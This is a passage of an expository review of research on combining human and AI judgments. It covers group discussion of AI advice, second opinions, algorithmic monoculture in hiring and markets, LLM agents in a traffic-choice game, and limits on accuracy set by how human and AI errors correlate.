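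Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the differences above held in a set of 1,000 cases, the tiebreaker method would make about 80 fewer errors than advised people on the 770 cases that the AI got right, and about 27 more on the 230 that it got wrong. That exchange is worthwhile unless an error on a case the AI got wrong does more than about three times as much harm as an error on a case it got right.

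That could happen if the AI's failures are mostly missed cancers and the errors it prevents are mostly false alarms. The ten datasets don't suggest this is usual. In every dataset, the tiebreaker method detected more of the true positives, such as real cancers, than advised people did, but it correctly cleared more of the negatives in only half of them. These are totals over all cases, though, and a patient whose cancer the AI misses doesn't benefit from the cancers it finds in other patients.

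The method also concentrates errors on the cases the AI gets wrong. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, independent unaided people would make 15% of their errors on those cases. Under the tiebreaker method, the share rises to 50%. If many hospitals used the same AI and the same rule, their patients would get fewer wrong diagnoses in total, but the remaining ones would more often be the same mistake repeated across hospitals.

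Most such AI systems produce a probability, and an organisation that fears one kind of error more than the other can adjust the cutoff above which that probability counts as a positive answer. With a lower cutoff, an AI that looks for cancer, for example, misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. *The hybrid confirmation tree* reports that in each of its six datasets, there was at least one cutoff at which combining human and AI judgments found more true positives and raised fewer false alarms than a vote among three people.

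At the lowest possible cutoff, the AI calls every scan positive, so it contributes nothing to the diagnosis. A patient is then recalled if either doctor flags her scan. If each doctor independently finds 70% of the tumours that the AI would have missed at a higher cutoff, the pair now catches 91% of them, instead of 49%. But if each doctor also wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, the pair will recall 19% of them. Every scan that the first doctor clears also needs a second reading.

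## Groups that discuss their answers

When doctors answer separately, nobody hears their reasons. If one of them has spotted a tumour that the AI and her colleagues missed, her colleagues may outvote her. In a discussion, she can point to the spot on the scan, and colleagues who had accepted the AI's answer may see it too. But if most of them already agree with the AI, she may doubt herself during the discussion or give in to avoid an argument, and the group makes a unanimous mistake.

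Suppose three people have seen an AI's answer. Each independently has a 40% chance of starting the discussion with the right answer if the AI is wrong, and a 90% chance if it is right. The table shows how often the group ends up right, depending on how it settles disagreements.

| How the group settles disagreements | Right when the AI is wrong | Right when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the right answer persuades the others | 78% | 99.9% |
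| The larger side prevails | 35% | 97% |
| The group follows the AI unless everyone rejects its answer | 6% | 99.9% |

These groups are almost equally accurate when the AI is right, so a hospital couldn't tell from those cases how a group would cope with an AI error.

Psychologists call the pattern in the top row "truth wins". Patrick Laughlin, who studied group problem-solving, argued that it depends on whether a member can demonstrate to the others that an answer is correct. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can often do this, but someone who believes that a defendant won't reoffend can only give reasons for that belief.

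### Social influence without AI

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as crime figures, with five rounds per question. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd as a whole did not become more accurate.

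If the four people who guessed 80, 95, 110 and 135 all move halfway towards their average of 105, their new guesses are 92.5, 100, 107.5 and 120. The mean individual squared error falls from 437.5 to 128.1, but the average is still 105. The true value is 100, so the group is still 5 too high, although its members now seem to agree much more.

The average changes only if some people move further than others. If only the person who guessed 135 moves halfway, the average improves to 101.25, but if only the person who guessed 95 does so, it worsens to 106.25. Influence therefore helps this group if the people who move furthest are those whose guesses pull the average away from the truth.

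Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) that when everyone in a network had equal influence, the crowd's average became more accurate, because less accurate people tended to revise their estimates more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the others drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was good. An AI that everyone consults is in a similar position to that central person.

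Discussion can also improve accuracy. Navajas and colleagues (2018) had a live audience of more than 5,000 people answer questions alone and then discuss some of them in groups of five. Averaging the answers agreed on by just four groups gave a more accurate result than averaging all the individual answers. *Perceptual judgments made better by indirect interactions* reports a benefit even without conversation. People who took turns judging an object's location made smaller errors than people who repeatedly revised their own judgments, so the gain didn't come merely from trying again.

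Incentives may affect whether people maintain useful disagreement. In the experiment reported in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, people whose pay depended on their own answers conformed when they saw others' answers, and they became less accurate. When pay depended on the group's result, seeing others' answers reduced neither diversity nor accuracy. However, the overall difference in diversity between the two pay schemes was not clear, so the evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests.

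People can also lose the benefits of diversity by listening to each other too little. In *Individuals fail to reap the collective benefits of diversity*, Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2018) asked groups to classify cartoon characters as cooperators or defectors. Only some of the characters' features were informative, and people had different beliefs about which. Each person decided alone before receiving information from the rest of the group. People relied too heavily on their own information, so they missed benefits that their differing beliefs could have brought.

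Listening more would not help if people listened to the wrong member. *If it doesn't help, it doesn't hurt?* reports that exchanging and discussing information harmed gender-diverse teams when members misjudged who was competent. In a group with an AI, members may also misjudge the AI's competence.

Discussion can also add to the similarity that shared AI advice creates. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that group members adapt to one another as they interact, even when they start with different knowledge.

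### Groups that followed the AI more

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 small groups. Participants read profiles of real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw COMPAS's prediction. COMPAS is a commercial program that several American states have used to assess this risk. Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned the true outcomes, so they had some idea of how often the program was wrong. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

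The outcomes of the six test cases were also known, so the researchers could measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. COMPAS was right on about 57% of the cases in the test pool.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answers right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI's correct advice 13 percentage points more often than individuals did, and its wrong advice 15 points more often. Groups were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Discussion made people more willing to accept advice (c fell from −0.2 to −0.6) but no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice (d′ was about 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups). These values include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway, so they aren't comparable with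 the earlier ones.

With an AI that is right in 57% of cases, the extra correct advice barely outweighs the extra wrong advice. If the AI had been right in 75% of cases and people had responded the same way, groups would have been about six points more accurate than individuals, but still more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

The chat logs contain examples of both effects of discussion. In one group, a member was unsure whether the defendant would reoffend and noted that the machine predicted it. Another member disagreed, because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile, and persuaded the others. In another group, a member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

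Using the AI to break ties may explain much of the result. Groups were meant to have three members, but 43 of the 92 had only two because people dropped out or the software removed them for inactivity, and a pair that disagrees has no majority. Suppose that members would have decided independently and as accurately as the individuals did, that groups of three took the majority view, and that pairs followed the AI whenever they disagreed. Groups would then have followed correct advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time, close to the actual 76% and 68%.

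This match shows that a rule for breaking ties could be enough to produce the extra reliance, without people pressuring one another, though it doesn't prove that groups worked that way. A hospital could change such a rule, for example by sending disputed cases to another doctor.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody confidently disagrees. Members of groups that correctly overruled the AI were more confident than individuals who correctly overruled it (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Deferring to a confident objector would protect a group if the objector were usually right, but the experiment didn't track who changed whose mind.

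It did include a rough test of whether varied groups do better. Before the main experiment, participants judged eight defendants without AI. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much each person's predictions depended on the defendant's race and on the seriousness of the charge. They classed a group as highly diverse if every pair of its members differed in the direction of at least one of these effects.

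The 13 highly diverse groups followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they weren't significantly more accurate. When two defendants differed only in race, the diverse groups also tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, while the other groups rated the two almost alike. These results are tentative because there were so few diverse groups, but they fit the argument that variety can reduce reliance on an AI without helping people find its mistakes.

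### Hearing a second opinion

A colleague's disagreement may influence a person even if the two never talk. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews and saw an AI's answers, 15 of which were right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw the answers of another person who had judged the reviews without AI.

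The researchers drew these second opinions from three sets of people who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. All three kinds made participants less likely to follow advice, whether it was wrong or correct. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

With peers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. Because the AI gave 15 right answers and only five wrong ones, these changes amount to a loss of about 1.6 percentage points in accuracy. The same changes would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time.

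Participants responded to a disagreeing peer in much the same way whether the peer or the AI was right. The researchers' regression implies that a disagreeing peer from the 77% set lowered a typical participant's chance of following the AI on a typical review from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. A peer who agreed with the AI did not make people follow it more.

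The peers' answers differed greatly in how useful they were:

| Peers' usual agreement with the AI | Disagreed when the AI was right | Disagreed when the AI was wrong | Chance that the AI was wrong, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 18% | 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 49% | 53% | 27% |
| 30% | 69% | 73% | 26% |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures and the AI's 25% error rate. Disagreement from the 30% set was almost useless as a sign that the AI was wrong, because these peers rejected its correct answers nearly as often as its wrong ones. They had the highest *q* of the three sets, at 73%, yet judged only about 42% of all the reviews correctly. Someone can therefore have a high *q* by contradicting the AI indiscriminately, and a group that listens to her will lose correct answers.

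Even when a peer from the 77% set disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right. A participant with no opinion should have kept following the AI, although one who already had doubts might reasonably have switched. These rates come from only three peers in each set, so they describe the opinions participants saw, not people in general.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four conditions with second opinions, participants were less accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer.

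The third experiment, with 336 people, let participants choose when to see a second opinion. Only about a third of those with this option used it. The researchers compared those who did with people of similar age, education and other characteristics who didn't have the option. Among the 31 who asked for opinions from the 77% set, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their counterparts. Under-reliance didn't rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their counterparts, but this difference could be due to chance.

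This is the only sign of selective reliance in the three experiments, and it has two weaknesses. People who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in ways that age and education don't capture. They also requested opinions only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (51% of the time compared with 47%), so they were poor at recognizing when they needed one. Those who could request opinions from the 30% set followed both wrong and correct advice less, as in the first experiment.

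A real colleague could have explained why a review that seemed positive was sarcastic. Lu and colleagues suggest giving people the reasons for a second opinion, so that they can assess those reasons and not just the fact that it differs from the AI's answer.

### Puzzles whose answers people can demonstrate

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues let master's students talk face to face about logic puzzles with provable answers. The students worked on 19 puzzles with what looked like a chatbot, but the researchers had scripted its answers and explanations. These were right on the first nine puzzles and wrong on six of the last ten. The chatbot was right 68% of the time, but it made all its mistakes after the students had had time to start trusting it.

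Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Then 22 students saw the chatbot's answer and decided by themselves, while the rest worked in teams of four. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer before discussing the puzzle, and others saw it afterward. The article describes six teams, but its statistics imply seven, of which three saw the answer before the discussion and four saw it afterward.

Individuals with AI were right 69% of the time, about as often as the chatbot alone. Teams that saw the chatbot's answer before talking were right 79% of the time, and teams that talked before seeing it were right 75% of the time. Neither kind of team did significantly better than the chatbot.

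The teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer show how much discussion helped on its own. Combining members' individual answers, weighted by their confidence, would have produced 38 errors in 76 answers. The teams made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after seeing the chatbot's answer. Natali and colleagues conclude that talking to peers was the most powerful aid, but in these teams the larger improvement came after they saw the chatbot's answer. That step also included another minute of discussion, so the chatbot may not account for all of the improvement.

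Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, but not significantly more likely to stick with a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. This pattern is consistent with selective resistance and differs from the general increase in reliance in the recidivism experiment.

One explanation is that a student can prove to teammates that the chatbot has broken a puzzle's rule, whereas nobody can prove what a defendant will do in two years. Another is that the students committed to their own answers before seeing the AI's, while participants in the recidivism experiment saw the AI's prediction from the start. The comparison between teams and individuals is also uneven, because a team's starting answer combined several people's views, so when it was right, some of them could defend it. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation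 is correct.

The sample is also very small. With seven teams and six wrong AI answers, there were at most 42 cases in which a team faced an AI mistake, and fewer in which the team had started with the right answer. Teams could therefore have rejected correct advice much more often than individuals did without the difference reaching statistical significance.

Teams that talked before getting the chatbot's advice were misled less often by its mistakes than teams that got the advice first, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Final accuracy differed by four points, or about three answers out of 76, which is too small a difference to show which order is better.

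### A search with a visible score

Groups can also work together without talking, by building on one another's attempts. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, had players guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "lantern". After each guess, the player saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. A player made ten guesses, then the software passed the best one and its score to the next player. Each game had ten such rounds.

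The researchers compared chains of people, chains of AI players, and chains in which each round went at random to a person or an AI. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. The table shows the best score in each round, averaged over all rounds. The hidden word itself would score about 202.

| Players in the chain | Average best score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 |
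| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| People and Gemini | 87.8 |

Chains of people and Gemini also averaged higher than human-only chains, though the human-only chains caught up in the last two rounds.

Gemini got stuck because it kept guessing words close to the hint, even when the hint had a low score. Only 37% of the words in an all-Gemini game were distinct, compared with 58% in mixed games. People were more willing to try an unrelated word when the hint was poor. In mixed chains, the AI's rounds improved considerably, while people scored about as well as they did with other people.

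Li and colleagues also varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it made Gemini's guesses slightly more varied but did not improve its scores. At least in this task, added randomness did not provide the benefit of having players who searched differently.

The experiment by Li and colleagues can't show whether groups resist wrong AI advice, because players never received any. Players could see from the score how good a guess was, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust the player who made it, and they didn't know that some guesses came from an AI. The setup was therefore close to Hong and Page's relay of problem solvers, rather than a group that has to judge whether an answer is right.

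### How often people and AI do better together

These experiments don't show how common complementarity is. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addressed that question with a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies. It compared each human-AI combination with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combinations scored almost a quarter of a standard deviation lower (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

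That is a demanding comparison. The combinations did better on average than people alone, so in many of the studies people benefited from an AI but would have done better still by leaving the task to it. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when people made decisions, but the results for creating content were more favourable.

The experiments in this section broadly fit that pattern. The mixed chains in the word search clearly outperformed both people and AI. In the recidivism experiment, groups were right 57.8% of the time and the AI about 56.7%. In the film-review experiment, even the people who chose to see helpful second opinions were right slightly less often than the AI (73% against 75%). The puzzle-solving teams did better than their AI, but not reliably.

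The meta-analysis mostly covers people combined with an AI system, not groups whose members respond to it in different ways, so its negative average doesn't rule out a benefit for such groups. In the earlier voting example, one advised person was less accurate than the AI alone, which would count as a failure. But a vote that combined the AI's answer with those of eleven people who had answered first was more accurate than either the AI or the people alone.

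The meta-analysis also doesn't show that real groups would achieve this, since the example assumes that people's errors are independent. The tiebreaker method in *Beyond AI advice* is closer to a group, but its two people never talk to each other. Research on human teams doesn't settle the question either, as Cui and Yasseri find no consensus on which kinds of diversity help or harm a group.

A direct test would measure how people respond to right and wrong AI advice, then put them into groups whose members respond similarly or differently. It would also compare each group's agreed answer with a vote its members took before talking. Without that vote, researchers can't tell whether a group corrected the AI because someone persuaded the others or because most members had already rejected the AI's answer.

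## Decisions people take separately, without a vote

Employers, drivers and investors may all consult the same AI, but each acts on their own decision and lives with the result. Nobody counts their votes or averages their answers, so one person's right answer doesn't correct another's mistake. Varied responses to the AI can still keep them from all failing at once.

Suppose ten farmers in a village each choose between two seeds, only one of which will survive the season's weather. An AI picks the right seed in 80% of seasons. Each farmer working alone also picks the right seed in 80% of seasons, independently of the AI and the other farmers. Anyone who plants the wrong seed loses their harvest.

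| Farmers who follow the AI | Average number of lost harvests | Nobody loses | At least five lose | All ten lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 26% | 20% | 0.006% |
| 0 | 2 | 11% | 3% | 0.00001% |

In every row, each farmer loses the harvest in one season out of five, so a farmer who cares only about her own field has no reason to prefer one row to another, though the village might. If one surviving field can provide seed for everybody next year, having five farmers ignore the AI almost rules out disaster. If the village can feed only four ruined families through the winter, having five farmers ignore the AI makes practically no difference, because the other five still fail together whenever it is wrong. Variety also makes small losses more common. When five farmers ignore the AI, at least one family loses its harvest in 74% of seasons, compared with 20% when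 all ten follow it.

### Two employers and one algorithm

A shared algorithm can also make the average result worse, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. An applicant's true value is the same for both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available, and applicants accept any offer. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

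Suppose there are three applicants and only the best would do the job well. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator therefore puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

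| | Other firm uses an evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each firm is more likely to hire the best applicant if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each has a 43.8% chance of hiring that applicant, compared with 44.2% if both used evaluators. The chance that one of them hires the best applicant is 87.6% when both use the algorithm, 88.4% when both use evaluators, and 89.4% when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses evaluators.

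If both firms use the same algorithm and it ranks the best applicant last, neither firm hires her. With separate evaluators, the firm that hires second ranks the remaining applicants afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which can hire its top two choices today, or hire one today and rank the rest again tomorrow.

Their general result depends on two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either must be better, on average, than the runner-up in the same ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that rival leaves better applicants behind. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms prefer to use, although they would be better off if both used human evaluators.

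To see why, suppose the algorithm is just good enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If the firm switched to its evaluator and the rival then did the same, the firm would gain from the rival's switch, because the rival would leave better applicants behind. Both firms therefore lose by using the algorithm instead of evaluators. If the algorithm is very slightly better than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but most of that loss remains.

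### How much does sharing cost employers?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three applicants and bell-shaped errors, welfare can be about 4% lower. In an example with three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Some patterns of error produce no loss. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of rankings, the runner-up in a shared ranking is as good on average as the applicant chosen using a separate ranking. With 15 applicants and a different pattern of errors, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is accurate enough, firms do better by sharing it than by using separate evaluators.

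Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their rankings freely, the people hired are worth in total at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. If firms hired less than half of that value, at least half of it would still be available to firms that switched rankings. The proof assumes that no applicant has a negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings are biased enough, the loss can be unlimited. The researchers call their result "rather reassuring", although the bound still allows a market to lose nearly half its value.

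If every firm pursues the same few applicants at the top of a shared ranking, many searches fail, so a firm may do better by pursuing someone lower on the list. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly when firms choose strategically instead of simply following the ranking.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human evaluators share errors too. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with a foreign accent. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. But firms did best when they shared a ranking based on the average of the independent estimates. Someone would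 have to collect every firm's estimates to produce that ranking, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

For an applicant, the equivalent of a mass failure is rejection by every employer. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to decide whether to recommend them. The models turned down about 42% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider. At that rate, if the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which would be extremely rare if the decisions were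 independent.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US employers. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one may be rejected everywhere even if each employer judges her separately. The vendor also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so its models often scored the same performance. The data show that rejections cluster, but not how much using different vendors would reduce the clustering or how many rejections were mistakes.

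Hedden and Raghavan add that variety can't reduce the number of people without jobs if the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without whichever algorithms the firms use, and variety changes only which ten. A shared ranking can even benefit the successful applicants, since someone every firm wants can pick her favourite firm. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) likewise finds that more correlated rankings make outcomes more efficient, but that inequality can grow if the rankings are more correlated for one group than for another.

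### A warning that kept drivers on the crowded road

Some options get worse as more people choose them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied this with a game about two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of drivers on it. If *p* is the share on one road, the average travel time in minutes is:

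60 + 160 × (p − ½)²

An even split therefore takes 60 minutes, and everyone choosing the same road takes 100.

In the main experiment, groups of 50 AI agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, chose roads over 60 rounds, with each round representing a day. Each agent had access to its own recent travel times. The researchers tested four different daily messages, running ten groups with each.

| Daily message | Typical average travel time |
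|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% used the same road. In explaining their choices, the agents mostly mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, yet hardly any agent switched. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by changing roads while the others stayed. The researchers continued the ten groups to round 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them.

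They also had 240 people play for 40 rounds in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter travel times. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and six saw the tip and warning. People averaged about 62 minutes with either message, while groups of 20 agents averaged 73 with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road on fewer than 10% of days, but only 11 of 120 people did. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and these habits persisted from the first half of the session to the second.

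Varied habits could explain why the people stayed balanced, but Ezaki and colleagues didn't isolate their effect. Twenty drivers who each tossed a coin every day would also average 62 minutes. Traffic can stay balanced as long as drivers' choices don't all move together. Sending different messages helped the agents for the same reason. When the researchers warned five of 20 agents and gave the rest yesterday's travel times, the agents averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none were warned and 95 when all were.

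Which road is faster depends on what other drivers do, whereas a tumour is there however many doctors look for it. Even a correct traffic forecast fails if every driver responds by taking the same road, so no single recommendation can be right for all of them. Varied choices therefore shorten the average trip, and a driver who leaves the crowded road helps herself as well as the others.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its average with the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even when they were given only the tip. All the prompts also told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess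 the tip.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone saw the tip and warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average | Agents' average | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The more agents there were, the more often people took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents on one road, five people can't balance the traffic even if they all take the other road. The agents did better than in all-agent groups, but the remaining congestion still made them worse off. If they had been driving for clients, those clients would have been worse off because their agents chose the same road.

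Other evidence also suggests that AI agents are slow to diversify their choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices when a game rewarded them for differing, while people diverged. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the agents initially made extremely similar choices. How long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the agents chose.

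### Investors who read the same forecast

Investors face a similar problem, because a bargain disappears once enough people buy it. Many may already share advisers. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Of those who used AI, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations.

Prices can be accurate even when traders behave alike. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price moved closer to the asset's true value when AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The random traders were varied, but their trades carried no information. But in a simulation described in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), AI traders that had read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together.

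When many people make the same mistake at once, they can lose more in total than if each had made it alone. *A simulation of the insurance industry* notes that similar portfolios may make a sell-off much worse. One firm forced to sell its assets may find buyers at a normal price, but ten firms selling the same assets at once will push the price down for all of them.

### Who pays for ignoring good advice?

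The farmers in the first example gave up nothing by ignoring the AI, because it was no more accurate than they were. If it were instead right in 95% of seasons, a farmer who ignored it would lose her harvest in 20% of seasons rather than 5%. If one of the ten did so, the average number of lost harvests per season would rise from 0.5 to 0.65, but the chance of the village losing all ten harvests would fall from 5% to 1%.

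This is worthwhile for the village only if losing all ten harvests at once does more damage than losing ten in separate years, by the equivalent of at least 3.75 harvests (0.15 / 0.04). A second independent farmer would lower the chance of total loss only from 1% to 0.2%, so the extra damage would have to equal at least 18.75 harvests to justify her losses too. If one surviving field is enough, a village therefore needs very few people to ignore a good adviser.

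The farmer who ignores the AI bears the whole burden of doing so, while the other nine are protected without giving anything up, so each farmer would rather leave it to someone else. *You Only Die Once*, a paper on interdependent risks, describes similar incentives in vaccination and airline security, where a person's willingness to pay to reduce a risk depends on what others do. The villagers could compensate the independent farmer or take turns. They could also each plant a tenth of their land with seed they chose themselves. The average loss would again be 0.65 harvests, but all ten would share it equally.

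Many decisions can't be divided the way a field can, and for these, sharing risk fairly may conflict with preventing people from all losing at once. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* builds on a 1980 result by Ralph Keeney, who proved that the two aims always conflict when people's risks are independent. If one of two people is certain to lose and the other is safe, they never lose together. If each has an independent 50% chance of losing, the risk is fairer, but both lose a quarter of the time.

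In medicine, the person who rejects the advice usually isn't the one who suffers. If a doctor ignores a correct AI warning, her patient's cancer goes untreated, and that patient gains nothing from other doctors making different mistakes. Ten cancers missed on one day are about as bad as ten missed over a year, so a hospital has little reason to accept more missed cancers just to spread them out.

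There might be a reason for variety if it helped doctors learn which method works better. Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of such learning perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. In their simulation, people choose one after another between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. A run of bad luck can make the better option look worse, and if everyone relies on the same record, people may stop trying it. The simulated society identified the better option more often when groups kept separate records. But people in those groups had less information to choose with, so early patients could fare worse while later ones benefit from the discovery.

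## How much independent human skill is needed

A farmer who ignores the AI protects her village only if she can choose a good seed without it. A hospital that relies on doctors to correct an AI needs doctors who can find what the AI has missed. How much protection these people provide depends on *q*, their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, and *q* can change over time.

### The ceiling on choosing between two answers

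Suppose a person and an AI both answer a question, and some method chooses one of the two answers. A perfect method would pick the right answer whenever either of them had it, but it would still fail when both were wrong. The highest possible accuracy is therefore:

1 − P(both wrong)

Both are wrong when the AI errs and the person would have erred too, so this equals:

AI's accuracy + (AI's error rate × q)

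The second term is the most a person can add. If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and *q* is 70%, accuracy can reach at most 97%.

The ceiling also depends on error correlation. If the person's error rate is *h*, the AI's is *m* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = hm + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

The table applies this to a person who is wrong on 30% of cases, working with an AI that is wrong on either 10% or 1%.

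| Error correlation | *q*, AI wrong on 10% | Ceiling | *q*, AI wrong on 1% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 97.0% | 70% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 95.6% | 24% | 99.2% |
| 0.15 | 49% | 94.9% | 2% | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 92.9% | not possible | not possible |
| 0.5 | 1% | 90.1% | not possible | not possible |

An error correlation of 0.5 here means that the person is right on almost none of the cases the AI gets wrong. Because she is wrong three times as often as the AI, she makes many errors that it doesn't, so the correlation can't rise above about 0.51 even if she fails on every case the AI gets wrong. With the more accurate AI, the limit is about 0.15. We therefore can't infer much about *q* from an error correlation unless we also know the error rates.

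A group's accuracy ceiling is one minus the chance that the AI and every member are all wrong. If an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and two people each catch 70% of its errors, the ceiling is 99.1% when they catch errors independently, but only 97%, the same as for one person, when they catch the same errors.

The ceiling applies to methods that choose among the answers given. People who discuss a question may reach an answer that none of them had at first, and an average of several estimates can be closer to the truth than any single estimate.

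### When the AI is rarely wrong

If *q* stays at 70% while the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the most a person can add falls from 7 percentage points to 0.7. That gain also becomes harder to achieve. If their errors are independent, the person and the less accurate AI disagree on 34% of cases, and the person is right in about one in five of those. With the more accurate AI, they still disagree on about 30% of cases, but the person is right in only one in 43.

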